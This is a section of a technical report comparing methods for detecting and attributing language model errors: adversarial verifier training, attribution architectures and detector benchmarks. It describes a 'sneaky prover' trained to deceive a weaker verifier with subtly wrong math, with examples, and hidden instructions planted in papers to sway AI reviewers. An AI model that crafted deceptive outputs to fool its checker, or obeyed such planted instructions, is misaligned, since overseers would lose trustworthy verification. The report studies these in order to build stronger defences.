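*HalluGuard* (2025), which presents a small verifier for RAG, uses a language model to write training claims from documents. Some claims follow from the document, some contradict it, and others are plausible but need outside knowledge to check. If a document says the Apollo 11 moonwalk lasted two and a half hours, the three kinds of claim might be that it lasted less than three hours, that it lasted six hours, and that the astronauts slept badly afterward. The claim about sleep could be mistaken for a supported one, but the contradictions are less useful because the prompt specifies claims "identifiable as incorrect upon a quick read". A developer who wanted a verifier to catch subtler errors could request contradictions that change only one number or name.

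A verifier trained without hostile examples can be easy to mislead. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) tested this on images, using one program to select features that help a classifier identify an image and another to select features that mislead it. When the misleading selections had no weight in training, the classifier still did well on helpful ones but withstood misleading ones only 37.9% of the time on one dataset and 10.4% on another. Giving the misleading selections some weight quickly restored its resistance without reducing ordinary accuracy. The effect on text could be larger or smaller.

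### OpenAI's prover-verifier games

A developer can also train a model and its verifier against each other. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI researchers did this with models from the GPT-4 family on grade-school math problems. They wanted the larger model to write solutions that a much smaller one could check, and hoped that these would also be easier for people to check.

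The larger model, called the prover, plays one of two roles, depending on its prompt. The helpful prover's task is to write a correct solution that the verifier accepts, and the sneaky prover's task is to write an incorrect one that the verifier accepts. In the main experiment, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's pretraining compute.

Each round first trains the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using solutions from the original model and the provers of earlier rounds. Reinforcement learning then trains the prover against this verifier. A solution that scores at or below the average for its problem gets a reward of −1. If a solution scores higher, its reward is the amount above the average if it suits the prover's role, and minus that amount if it doesn't.

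Suppose the sneaky prover writes four solutions with scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, for an average of 0.5. If the first solution is incorrect, it gets a reward of 1.5. If the second is correct, it gets −0.5, because the sneaky prover is supposed to write incorrect solutions. The other two get −1 each.

The sneaky prover's errors became subtler over time. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In round 1, the sneaky prover worked out that Shawna was 9, then wrote that five times 9 is 36. In round 3, it multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three, then correctly multiplied the resulting 15 by five to get 75.

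OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) also reports a test in which people had 45 seconds to judge each solution. Training a prover only to get right answers made its solutions longer and eventually almost unintelligible. People made nearly twice as many errors when judging these as when judging less optimized solutions. By the end of the game, the helpful prover was more accurate than the original model, and people could judge its solutions about as well.

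The prover-verifier game achieved only half the accuracy gain of training for right answers alone. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reports final accuracies of 60% with the game and 80% without it. This loss of accuracy is known as the legibility tax.

The verifier also became harder to deceive. Kirchner and colleagues trained new sneaky provers to attack it. After the initial round, none succeeded within 8,000 training steps against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's compute. Some attacks worked until round 4 against a verifier with a thousandth of the prover's compute. A verifier with as much compute as the prover didn't become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes.

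All of this evidence comes from one set of easy math problems with known answers. To use the same game for factual writing, a developer would need many questions with reliable answers.

### Separating the solution from the explanation

Kim and Lee tried to avoid the legibility tax by using one model to solve the problem and another to explain the solution. They train a solver only to get right answers, then freeze it. A translator learns to rewrite the solver's solution so that the verifier can check it. The translator loses reward if it changes the answer or makes a wrong answer convincing. A sneaky version of the translator writes convincing solutions with wrong answers to help train the verifier.

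With a Llama 2 7B solver, accuracy on grade-school math was 57.0% before translation and 56.9% after. Kim and Lee's version of the original game reached 22.3%, but they note that its prover couldn't reason before writing its solution, which may have lowered the score. They didn't test whether people found the translated solutions easier to check. The translation may also misrepresent how the solver reached its answer, because the translator only has to preserve the answer.

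*SafeReview* (2026) applied alternating training to models that review scientific papers. An attacker learns to insert hidden instructions in a paper, while the reviewing model learns to write the same review with or without them. *SafeReview* reports that new attacks could get past a reviewing model trained on one fixed set of attacks.

### Reworded questions that cause more errors

Hostile inputs can be reworded questions as well as false documents. In *The Illusionist's Prompt*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reworded questions from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, while trying to preserve their meaning. GPT-4o scored the errors in each answer from 0 to 10, with higher scores for worse errors.

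| Model and defense | Original question | Reworded question |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, no defense | 2.94 | 4.78 |
| GPT-4o mini, honesty prompt | 1.84 | 3.36 |
| GPT-4o mini, web search | 2.92 | 4.80 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, no defense | 2.45 | 4.13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, web search | 2.00 | 3.40 |
| Vicuna 7B, no defense | 4.23 | 5.52 |
| Vicuna 7B, edited hidden states | 4.08 | 4.88 |
| Vicuna 7B, modified token selection | 3.82 | 5.86 |

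Without a defense, rewording raised Gemini's error score by 69%, the largest relative increase. Some defenses helped, such as the honesty prompt, which lowered GPT-4o mini's score on reworded questions from 4.78 to 3.36. But rewording still raised the error score with every defense. The two Vicuna defenses need white-box access, and the others need only black-box access.

Some of the increase may come from rewording that changed the questions' meaning. The original and reworded questions had an average similarity of 0.66, where identical texts score 1 and randomly paired questions scored 0.07. The models are also old, and Wang and colleagues didn't test adversarial training as a defense.

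### Learning the opponent's habits

A model can become resistant to one kind of attack and more vulnerable to another. When Fang and colleagues removed the term that balances RAAT's four losses, accuracy rose from 82.1% to 82.8% on the harder attack, an added false passage, but fell from 82.7% to 79.9% on the easier one, an irrelevant passage.

A verifier can also learn to recognize its opponent's writing style instead of false claims. If one model writes all the false training claims and tends to make them longer, the verifier can do well by rejecting long claims. When Kirchner and colleagues tried a different reward, they suspected that the helpful and sneaky provers had developed distinct styles, which would have let the verifier tell them apart without checking the mathematics.

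The best precaution is to test with attacks from a different source than the training attacks. *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026) used Qwen3-32B to write hostile training inputs and GPT-4o to write the test inputs. Zhu and colleagues' main test was less independent because its false passages came from Mixtral, which is made by the same company as the attacker's Mistral model.

### Adversarial methods for users of closed models

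A user with black-box access can't train a closed model against an opponent, but can test it with hostile inputs before relying on it. For a RAG system, the user could add false passages to real search results and count how often the model repeats them. Rewording the same questions would instead test the model's sensitivity to phrasing. The rubric in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) is a useful template for grading the answers. It has separate criteria for whether the documents support the answer, whether the answer invents details such as dates or quotations, and whether it contradicts the documents.

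The test should include genuine material, because a system that rejects everything would also reject every false passage. The training set in *Beyond Belief* (2026) pairs 249 false notices, which the model should refuse to act on, with 249 genuine counterparts, which it should act on. The paper's tests measure both harmful actions and legitimate tasks completed.

The user can also train a separate verifier from an open-weight model, using supported claims and near misses based on their own documents. This verifier needs only the closed model's text. The user can also train the search component to rank false passages lower. *RAGuard* (2026) does this with passages that contain invented statements, reversed facts or faulty reasoning. It warns that the trained search model may partly memorize its training questions and be less reliable on new ones.

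In principle, a user could train a translator like Kim and Lee's for a closed model, because the translator reads only the solver's text. But many commercial models return only a summary of their reasoning, so the translator might have to invent the missing steps.

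## Architectures built for attribution

Ordinary training leaves no record of which document a model learned each fact from. Each training step changes a vast number of weights very slightly, and later steps change the same weights again. The changes from a web page about Apollo 11 end up mixed with those from billions of other texts. As Ley, Nguyen and colleagues explain in *Prototype Language Models* (2026), this is why tracing an answer to its training data takes difficult analysis after the fact.

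Facts stored in a model's weights are also hard to delete. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports that models can use their general abilities to reproduce memorized text, so removing the text from a trained model tends to damage those abilities.

Some researchers therefore change the model's design. One approach keeps facts in a separate store that people can read and edit. Another passes the model's output through parts with readable labels.

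### Consulting a store of text for each token

kNN-LM, introduced in 2020 by Urvashi Khandelwal and colleagues, adds a store of text to an ordinary model. To build the store, software runs the model over a collection of documents and saves the hidden state at each position, along with the token that came next. When the model writes, the software finds the saved hidden states closest to the current one. It counts the token that followed each of them, giving closer matches more weight, and mixes the result with the model's own probabilities:

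*p*(*y*) = *λ* × *p*store(*y*) + (1 − *λ*) × *p*model(*y*)

Suppose the text so far is "People first walked on the Moon in", and the three closest matches are at distances of 1, 1.5 and 2. The next token was "1969" in the first two and "1968" in the third, a passage about Apollo 8. Each match gets a weight of *e* to the power of minus its distance, or 0.368, 0.223 and 0.135, so "1969" has 81% of the total weight. With *λ* set to 0.3, the mixture looks like this:

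| Next token | Model alone | Store | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
| 1968 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.41 |
| All others | 0.10 | 0 | 0.07 |

The store changed the most likely answer from 1968 to 1969, and a developer can identify the two passages responsible. But 0.28 of the final 0.52 probability came from the model's own weights, and nobody can trace that part. Deleting the two passages wouldn't remove the fact from the model.

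RETRO, a 2022 design by Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues, retrieves whole passages and feeds them into extra attention layers inside the model, whereas RAG puts them in the prompt. The model can use anything in a passage, not just its next token. However, the passage's effect is no longer a separate term in a sum, so a developer would have to remove the passage to measure that effect.

### Models trained to look facts up

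In *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025) tried to keep facts out of the model's weights. Their training text contains database lookups, and the training loss excludes the facts they return, so the model learns when to look something up but isn't trained to predict the fact itself.

That database stores facts only as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Apollo 11, landing year, 1969", and the model has to write out every query. *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes both restrictions. Its store holds short stretches of ordinary text, each linked to its source document. Where the text requires a fact, the model writes a special marker. Software uses the hidden state at that marker as the query, finds the closest entry and copies its text, such as "1969", into the answer. The model then reads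 the copied text and continues writing.

One set of software teaches the model what to look up by marking the facts in the training text and writing a question for each. Training then moves the model's hidden state at each marker toward the vector for the matching question and away from the vectors for other questions.

For the copied words, this provides contributive attribution without estimation, because the software records which entry it used. The lookup can still return the wrong entry. If it returned the year of Apollo 8, the record would correctly show where the false date came from. Someone would still have to check whether the linked document supports the whole sentence. The main experiments measured whether answers were right, not how often the documents supported them.

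The table compares a Co-LMLM model with 360 million parameters to an ordinary model of the same size trained on the same text. The last column shows results for Co-LMLM with lookups turned off.

| Test | Ordinary model | Co-LMLM | Co-LMLM, lookups blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (general trivia) | 18.6% | 36.9% | 9.2% |
| PopQA (less-known subjects) | 18.9% | 50.6% | 17.3% |
| SimpleQA Verified (hard facts) | 1.3% | 21.7% | 0.5% |
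| T-REx (completing factual statements) | 50.5% | 54.5% | 33.3% |
| FActScore (biographies) | 11.9% | 33.3% | 16.2% |

Blocking lookups lowered every score, so the store supplies many of the facts. But without lookups, the model completed a third of the T-REx statements and did almost as well as the ordinary model on PopQA. Some of those answers could be guesses, but the weights probably still hold many facts.

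Feldman and colleagues point out that the model's 21.7% on SimpleQA Verified is about the same as GPT-4o-mini's score and higher than Claude Sonnet 4.5's. That is impressive for such a small model, although the benchmark is meant to measure factual recall without external sources.

Most of Co-LMLM's errors on PopQA came from retrieving the wrong entry. Fewer came from failing to make a lookup, and the model rarely misused a fact it had retrieved. Retrieval errors are easier to investigate than an ordinary model's errors because a developer can see the wrong entry. Forcing the model to make a lookup before answering raised scores by up to 9.3 percentage points.

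Deleting a fact means deleting its entries. Feldman and colleagues tried this on TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts. Afterward, a statistical test couldn't distinguish the model's behavior on the deleted facts from that of a model that had never had them, and the deletion didn't harm the edited model's other abilities. Real facts may be harder to delete, because the store built from Wikipedia alone has about 240 million entries and could easily contain several copies of a fact. The model's weights might also hold a copy.

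Updating facts may be easier than deleting them. *Mixture-of-Memories* (2026) adds several kinds of memory to a trained model without changing its weights. One is an editable store of facts. The system searches it once per question and uses a retrieved fact only if a separate check rates it as reliable. New facts take effect immediately, without retraining. But the original model keeps everything it learned, so deleting a fact from the store wouldn't make the model forget it if it had also learned that fact in training.

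### Concept bottlenecks

The other approach leaves facts in the weights but makes the last step of the computation readable. A concept bottleneck is a layer in which each number stands for an idea that people have named. For example, a bird classifier might first estimate whether the bird in a photo has a red breast or a hooked beak, then choose a species using only these estimates. If the final step is a weighted sum, anyone can see how much the red-breast estimate added to the score for "robin".

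*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) traces this design to 2020 work by Pang Wei Koh and colleagues. Training needs labels for the concepts as well as for the final answers. No list of named concepts can cover everything a model needs to write text or draw pictures, so later versions added an unknown channel for the remaining information.

### How Steerling-8B produces a token

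Guide Labs, which develops interpretable models, used this design in Steerling-8B, an open-weight language model with 8 billion parameters. The company released the model in February 2026, and Madsen and colleagues published the full paper in August.

To make a list of concepts, a language model tagged 44 million passages, and its roughly 14 million different tags were grouped into 33,732 concepts. A smaller model then used the list to label the training text. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people saw the words most strongly associated with each concept and rated how well different names fit them. The generated names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

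Just before Steerling-8B scores the possible tokens, it splits its final hidden state, *h*, into three parts:

*h* = *k* + *u* + *ε*

The known part, *k*, is a weighted sum of vectors for the named concepts, using at most 32 for any token. The unknown part, *u*, is a similar sum for about 101,000 concepts that the model formed during training and nobody named in advance, using at most 128 for any token. The residual, *ε*, is whatever remains.

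The score for a token, before the software turns scores into probabilities, is the product of *h* and that token's own vector, *w*. The score therefore splits in the same way:

score = *k* · *w* + *u* · *w* + *ε* · *w*

Suppose "1969" has a score of 10. A named concept for space exploration might contribute 3 points, a named concept for historical dates 2, unknown concepts 4, and the residual 1. These contributions always add up exactly to the score.

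The concept layer accounts for 4% of Steerling-8B's parameters. On seven standard benchmarks, the base model averaged 51.6%, while six open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much compute averaged 57.8%. The base model scored higher than Llama 2 7B (48.2%) but much lower than OLMo 2 7B (67.3%). The gap was larger after training to follow instructions. On a different set of six benchmarks, Steerling-8B then averaged 33.6%, while five comparable models averaged 45.4%.

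These comparisons don't show how much of the gap is due to the concepts, because the models also differ in training data and other respects. In more controlled experiments with smaller models, Madsen and colleagues trained the same designs with and without the concept layer. They report that adding the layer caused a small drop in performance, which did not grow with compute.

### Three kinds of attribution in one model

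Steerling-8B can link its output to the prompt, to concepts and to training text, but these links mean different things.

To estimate how much each prompt token affected the output, the software gradually changes the token's vector from a blank to its real value and adds up the gradients along the way. The blank has a meaning in Steerling-8B because the model learned to write by filling in hidden tokens, whereas most language models are trained without such blanks.

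The software reads each concept's contribution directly from the sum. These contributions show which topics raised a token's score, but they give little evidence of whether the token is correct. Concepts for space exploration and historical dates would probably raise the score of "1968" almost as much as that of "1969".

To find similar training text, the software converts the model's hidden states for a piece of the answer into a vector and finds the closest matches among about 11 billion passages. Madsen and colleagues label this "similarity not causation" and say they don't estimate what would happen without a given passage. In their test, the correct passage was among the top ten results 96.8% of the time. However, the queries were passages from the collection itself, so the test doesn't measure how well the system finds the sources of the model's answers.

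Guide Labs' launch announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), said the model could trace output to the training data that "drove the output". A follow-up post, *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026), described tracing answers to documents that had shaped them. In one example, it lists passages about Abraham Lincoln under the sentence "Barack Obama was the 44th US president". The passages are on a related topic, but they neither support the sentence nor show where the model learned it. Similar text can be a useful starting point for an investigation, but it is not corroborative or contributive attribution until someone checks that it supports the output or helped produce it.

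### Prototypes tied to training examples

Another Guide Labs project, with Harvard researchers, comes closer to estimating influence. Ley and colleagues call it PRISM (Prototypes for Interpretable Sequence Modeling). It is unrelated to a hallucination detector with the same name.

PRISM has thousands of learned vectors called prototypes. For each token, the model finds the prototypes most similar to its final hidden state and rebuilds that state as a weighted sum of them, plus a residual. Training pulls each prototype toward hidden states that real text produces, so a developer can see what kind of text a prototype represents by looking up the training passages whose hidden states are near it. The developer can also suppress a prototype to change what the model writes.

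This also makes influence functions faster to compute, because the calculation covers the prototypes instead of all the weights, and each training token affects only a few prototypes. After preparing the training data once, the researchers could answer a query 470 times as fast as with EK-FAC. The two methods' rankings overlapped substantially, but the researchers don't treat EK-FAC's rankings as ground truth. The calculation also holds the residual fixed and ignores how training examples changed the rest of the network.

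The speed test used a model with 124 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. Ley and colleagues trained versions with up to 1.6 billion parameters, which either beat comparable ordinary models or came within 2.5 percentage points of them on average. It is not yet known whether the influence estimates are as useful on those larger models.

### Do the named concepts cause the output?

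*Steerling-8B*, a post about the release on GreaterWrong, a site that mirrors the forum LessWrong, noted that Guide Labs appeared to train the model's concept activity to match labels. It argued that this could make the model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions. The risk is similar to that of using a hallucination probe as a reward.

The design addresses part of this objection. If the concept for space exploration adds 3 points to the score for "1969", removing that contribution and leaving everything else unchanged lowers the score by exactly 3, whereas a probe on an ordinary model doesn't guarantee such a match.

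But the exact sum doesn't show that the labels are right. The residual is *h* minus the other two parts, so the sum would be exact even if someone shuffled all the concept names. Madsen and colleagues discuss a related problem, concept leakage, in which a concept carries information that its name leaves out, as when a concept named "sports" also carries information about gender. During pretraining, they often replaced the model's concept estimates with the correct labels, which makes it harder for concepts to carry extra information.

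Some evidence suggests that the concepts' names fit. After pretraining, an LLM judge rated how well each concept's name matched the tokens that concept promoted most, and the average score was 3.73 out of 5. Pretraining had not directly taught the model to link concepts to particular words.

The developers also tested steering with the concepts' own vectors. For each of 72 concepts, an LLM judge scored the presence of the concept and the quality of the text from 0 to 2.

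| Method | Concept present | Text quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Concept described in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering clearly changes what the model writes about, but it worked less well than the design might suggest. After pretraining, about a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. The further training included practice in responding to added concepts and favoring associated words, so the last row partly reflects that practice. Even after this training, the overall score was no better than the earlier model's score with a simple prompt.

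Guide Labs also reported cutting harmful answers from 80% to 29% by controlling concepts in the base model. One technique copied the whole pattern of concept activity from the sentence "I cannot help with that". This shows that the concept layer can control output, but not that each named concept does what its name suggests. The post doesn't report how often the intervention blocked harmless requests.

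A more direct test would turn off one named concept at a time while the model writes ordinary text, without first training it for steering, and check whether the text changes as the name predicts. Comparing the results with those for shuffled names would show how much the names help predict the changes.

### What the unknown channel and residual hide

The launch post said that concepts made up more than 84% of the contribution to each token. Madsen and colleagues report 87.6% after further training. Both figures include unknown concepts as well as named ones. If named concepts contributed 1 point to a token's score, unknown concepts 7.8 and the residual 1.2, the measure would be 88%, but the named concepts would explain only a tenth of the score. People can try to name the unknown concepts afterward, but those names would need testing too.

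The residual is small but seems important during training, though the finished model may depend on it less. In a test, training a smaller model without the residual raised the concepts' share to 100% but reduced the model's abilities enough that the developers kept the residual. Removing it from the finished Steerling-8B had only a small effect on several benchmarks, according to the launch post.

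Named and unknown concepts can also carry some of the same information, so suppressing a named concept may leave some of its information in the unknown channel. A measure of this overlap fell from 1.91 to 1.55 during the further training but rose to 2.86 after the model learned to follow instructions.

Even perfect concept names would explain only the final step. The sum shows that the concept "space exploration" raised the score for "1969", but the layers that activated that concept are as hard to interpret as those of any other model. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that the whole model is understandable.

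### Who can use these designs

Users can download Steerling-8B and the Co-LMLM models and inspect them directly. They can't add these models' attribution features to a closed commercial model, and even its developers would find it hard to add them after training. When Ley and colleagues added prototypes to an ordinary model by fine-tuning, the link between the prototypes and training examples was much weaker than in a model trained with prototypes from the start.

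Training a new model for attribution requires extra preparation. The Steerling-8B team labeled 11 billion passages with concepts before pretraining the model, which took about 21 days on 320 graphics processors. The index for finding similar training text takes up about 808 gigabytes. An external store may be more useful to a company that wants answers from a controlled set of facts, because the company can correct an entry without retraining the model.

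None of the three teams has tested its design at the scale of the leading commercial models. The largest Co-LMLM model has 360 million parameters, the largest PRISM model 1.6 billion and Steerling-8B 8 billion. Madsen and colleagues estimate that the concept layer would make up less than 1% of a frontier model's parameters. They also found that their measures of interpretability improved with compute in smaller models, and those trends predicted most of Steerling-8B's results fairly well. This makes a larger version worth trying, but the concept layer could still substantially reduce the model's ability despite its size.

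## Detection methods compared across levels of access

It is hard to tell from separate studies whether more access to a model makes its errors easier to detect. Farquhar and colleagues found that semantic entropy beat a classifier trained on hidden states by about ten percentage points, but Obeso and colleagues found that a probe beat a version of semantic entropy by 16 points. The two groups used different models, questions and labels. A fair comparison would test every detector on the same answers and make the same labeled examples available for training each one.

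### OpenHalDet: 16 detectors on the same answers

Li and colleagues released OpenHalDet in June 2026 to provide the first half of this, a shared set of answers. Four open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters generated the answers on 17 datasets. Eight test question answering, and the rest cover retrieval, summaries, mathematics, science, code, tool use and reading in several languages. Detectors that compare repeated answers all used the same five extra samples. GPT-4o-mini labeled each answer as correct, hallucinated or an abstention by comparing it with reference answers, and the researchers left out the abstentions.

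The table gives AUROC averaged over the datasets. The last two columns show the detector with the highest average, first among those that don't use hidden states and then among those that do.

| Model | Black-box average | Gray-box average | White-box average | Best black-box or gray-box | Best white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.1% | 66.5% | 65.9% | 69.3% (SelfCheckGPT) | 75.5% (MIND) |
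| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.6% | 67.8% | 69.1% | 73.2% (perplexity) | 78.4% (SAPLMA) |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.6% | 64.6% | 65.0% | 71.8% (P(True)) | 75.7% (SAPLMA) |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.8% | 65.2% | 65.8% | 70.6% (P(True)) | 75.7% (MIND) |

Individual detectors vary widely around the averages, which show almost no benefit from access. On Llama-3.2-3B, white-box detectors ranged from 56.7% for contrast-consistent search to 75.5% for MIND, a small neural network that reads the last layer's hidden states. Because a user would pick one detector, the best score is more useful than the average of eight, and the best white-box detector led by four to six percentage points on every model. The scores in both of these columns are slightly inflated because the best detectors were chosen using the test results.

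Probes beat other detectors most clearly on tool use, where the model must select a tool and write a correctly formatted call to it. On Llama-3.2-3B, MIND scored 88.0%, while the best detector that didn't use hidden states scored 70.5%. The lead on the other three models was between 8 and 10 points. This lead disappeared on other tasks. For Llama-3.2-3B's summaries, a version of SelfCheckGPT scored 70.0%, and no white-box detector scored above 62.4%.

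Small differences between detectors on a single dataset are weak evidence that one is better. For Llama-3.2-3B, the code dataset HumanEval had only 33 usable answers, and MIND's score of 67.8% had a 95% confidence interval from 45% to 87%. Li and colleagues also used the test answers to set the direction of each detector's scores, and no reported AUROC is below 50%. A detector that ranked answers backward, with a true AUROC of 40%, would therefore appear to score 60%, although a user wouldn't know to reverse its scores.

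Some entries look wrong. HaloScope, another white-box method, has identical scores for the two Llama models on nine of the 17 datasets, which is very unlikely if the models give different answers. On Qwen3-8B, length-normalized entropy matches perplexity exactly on 13 datasets. When the software has no probabilities for the extra samples, it uses those of a single answer, and the two methods then rank answers identically. These problems don't affect the best detectors, but they are another reason to distrust the averages.

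### What each detector costs to run

Li and colleagues also timed the detectors on Llama-3.2-3B, using up to 100 examples from each of four datasets. Perplexity took an average of 4.5 seconds per dataset, and the probe SAPLMA took 4.6. P(True) took 174 seconds because the model had to write an assessment of each answer. Most methods that use repeated answers took between 434 and 444 seconds, nearly all of it spent generating the extra answers.

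MIND took 84 seconds, almost all of it to prepare hidden states. SAPLMA needs these too, but its reported time may leave out this step and so be too low. Even at 84 seconds, a probe is about five times as fast as repeated sampling. The timings don't include labeling answers to train the probe.

### Access and training

Besides greater access to the model, the strongest white-box detectors in OpenHalDet had the advantage of training on labeled answers from the same datasets used to test them. None of the black-box or gray-box detectors were trained.

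The paper's table of methods understates this. It lists MIND as unsupervised and the semantic entropy probe as trained on semantic entropy, but according to the implementation notes, the researchers trained both on the benchmark's labels of correct and hallucinated answers. They also trained SAPLMA, ICR Probe and PRISM (the hallucination detector, not the language model design) on these labels. HaloScope used the labels to choose its settings, and contrast-consistent search used them only to decide which end of its scale meant "hallucinated". EigenScore didn't use them.

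Splitting the white-box detectors by their use of labels gives a different picture:

| Model | Gray-box, untrained | White-box, labels used for settings at most | White-box, trained on labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.8% | 60.3% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.6% | 59.9% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 65.2% | 59.9% | 69.3% |

EigenScore, the only white-box detector that used no labels, scored between 61% and 65%, below the gray-box average on every model. The white-box lead therefore comes entirely from detectors that used hidden states and were trained on labels. Training doesn't guarantee a good result, since ICR Probe was trained and never averaged more than 61.1%.

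The comparison between black-box and gray-box detectors doesn't have this problem, because neither group was trained. Token probabilities raised the average by less than half a point on the Llama models and by three to four points on the Qwen models.

### Training detectors that have less access

OpenHalDet can't show how well a trained gray-box detector would have done, but other studies have tested such detectors. In *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025) asked a model about 50 yes-or-no questions after each answer, such as "Do you think your answer is correct?" They trained a linear classifier on the probability of "yes" for each question. The classifier often matched or beat classifiers trained on hidden states. On programming problems answered by GPT-4o-mini, its AUROC was 79.2%, compared with 56.0% for semantic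 entropy.

Sam and colleagues' method is gray-box in this report's terms because it needs token probabilities, although they call it black-box. They show that repeated sampling can replace the probabilities, but asking 50 questions ten times each would take 500 short requests for every answer.

Training on token probabilities alone also helps, though less. In *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), a trained detector scored 82.0% on trivia questions, and the best untrained one scored 79.0%. On a second set of questions, which the trained detector had not trained on, the scores were 64.8% and 62.5%. GURI, another trained gray-box detector, also had difficulty with new tasks, so this weakness isn't limited to probes.

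*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* by Li, Ma and Wang (2026) most directly tests whether access to hidden states improves error detection. They first trained a detector on everything available without hidden states: the prompt, the answer's text and length, token probabilities, and agreement among repeated answers. They then added the score from a hidden-state probe and measured the change in AUROC on the same answers.

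On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, the probe added 2.9 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and 6.0 for Llama-3.1-8B. The gain for Llama fell to 3.9 points when the first detector could read the model's full response as well as the option it chose, so some of the information the probe had added was already in the text.

In a second task, the models had to recall catalog numbers for hacking techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer counted as wrong if it contained a number that didn't exist. The probe added only 0.2 and 0.4 points, but there was almost no room to improve, so this result is weak evidence about hidden states in general. For Qwen, the catalog number itself predicted errors with an AUROC of 98%, perhaps partly because the same numbers could appear in both the training and test answers.

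Li, Ma and Wang tested only two small models in one field, but theirs is the best available estimate of how much access improves detection when training is equal. On the task with room for improvement, the gain is about three to six points. That is useful to a developer who already has the weights, but it seems a weak reason to switch from a much better closed model to an open one, since the better model may make fewer errors.

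### Labels from one judge, and few large models

Every OpenHalDet score depends on GPT-4o-mini's labels. The model was given reference answers, which makes labeling easier, but it could label a correct answer as a hallucination if the references didn't include it. It also labeled code by reading it, although running tests would have been more reliable. A trained probe can learn the biases in these labels along with the signs of real errors, which would raise its score without making it more useful.

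*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) shows that the choice of labels can change how detectors rank on the same Llama model's answers. With labels based on word overlap with the reference answer, perplexity had an average area under the precision-recall curve of 75.2%, ahead of answer length alone at 73.7%. With labels from an LLM judge, length scored 75.4% and perplexity 73.9%. Length also beat semantic entropy with both sets of labels. Detector evaluations should include answer length as a baseline, because it takes almost no computation and is hard to beat.

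Evidence on larger models is limited. Li and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on only seven datasets, where MIND averaged 79.6% and P(True), the best gray-box detector, averaged 74.0%. The gap was about the same on the smaller models. Among the detectors that don't use hidden states, the model's own stated confidence improved most, from 61% for Llama-3.2-3B to 71% for the 70B model on the same seven datasets. It was the best black-box detector for the 70B model. This is encouraging for users of closed models, but none of the models in OpenHalDet is nearly as capable as current frontier models.

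### Signals from the model compared with outside evidence

The detectors in OpenHalDet look for signs of error in the model or its answers, while a claim checker searches documents for evidence. Su and colleagues compared the two approaches in December 2025 with UniFact, a framework that applies both to the same newly generated answers.

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B answered 500 questions from each of six sets, some about single facts and some that required combining or comparing several. The comparison covered 13 detectors that use signals from the model and four verifiers that had to find their own evidence by searching Wikipedia. An LLM judge supplied the labels.

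Neither approach was better overall. A detector was the best single method on four of the six question sets for Llama and three of the six for Qwen, but this count favors detectors because the comparison included more than three times as many detectors as other methods.

Verifiers made mistakes when their searches failed. Llama or Qwen correctly named Taylor Momsen as the actress who played Cindy Lou Who in the film of *How the Grinch Stole Christmas*, but a verifier called the answer a hallucination because its search found nothing about her. After another failed search, a verifier accepted a false claim about who composed the theme from *S.W.A.T.* Detectors instead raised false alarms when the model could word a correct answer in many ways, as when it answered "Foo Fighters formed first" and added some history of the band.

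The two kinds of method are useful together. When a method of one kind was wrong, a method of the other kind was right 63% of the time on average, while another method of the same kind was right about 50% of the time. The simplest combination averages a detector's score and a verifier's. On Qwen's trivia answers, length-normalized entropy had an AUROC of 70.2% and a verifier had 81.2%, while averaging their scores gave 86.0%. On Llama's answers to real Google searches, the AUROCs were 73.7% and 75.4% separately and 82.2% combined.

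Another combination uses the verifier's verdict when the evidence supports or contradicts the answer, and the model's uncertainty when the evidence does neither. The best of the five combinations beat the best single method in 10 of the 12 pairings of model and question set. This is strong evidence for combining the two methods, but it doesn't fully support the paper's claim that combinations "consistently" did best.

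All five combinations used token probabilities or hidden states. A user with only black-box access could combine a verifier with SelfCheckGPT, which should help for the same reason, but Su and colleagues didn't test that combination.

### Why published scores are hard to compare

OpenHalDet and UniFact both tested SAPLMA on Llama-3.1-8B's answers to TriviaQA questions. It scored 91.7% in OpenHalDet and 60.1% in UniFact. Differences in the probe's training data probably explain part of the gap, since OpenHalDet trained it on answers to TriviaQA itself. They can't explain all of it, because there was also a gap between two similar methods that need no training. Perplexity scored 91.0% in OpenHalDet, and a score based on average token probability got 74.8% in UniFact. The two papers also used different prompts, answers and judges.

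The problem is worse when researchers measure different things. In *Mycelium*, Belikova and Rykov (2026) scored a single detector prediction against four kinds of annotation, using the usual metric for each. The scores ranged from 0.27 to 1.00.

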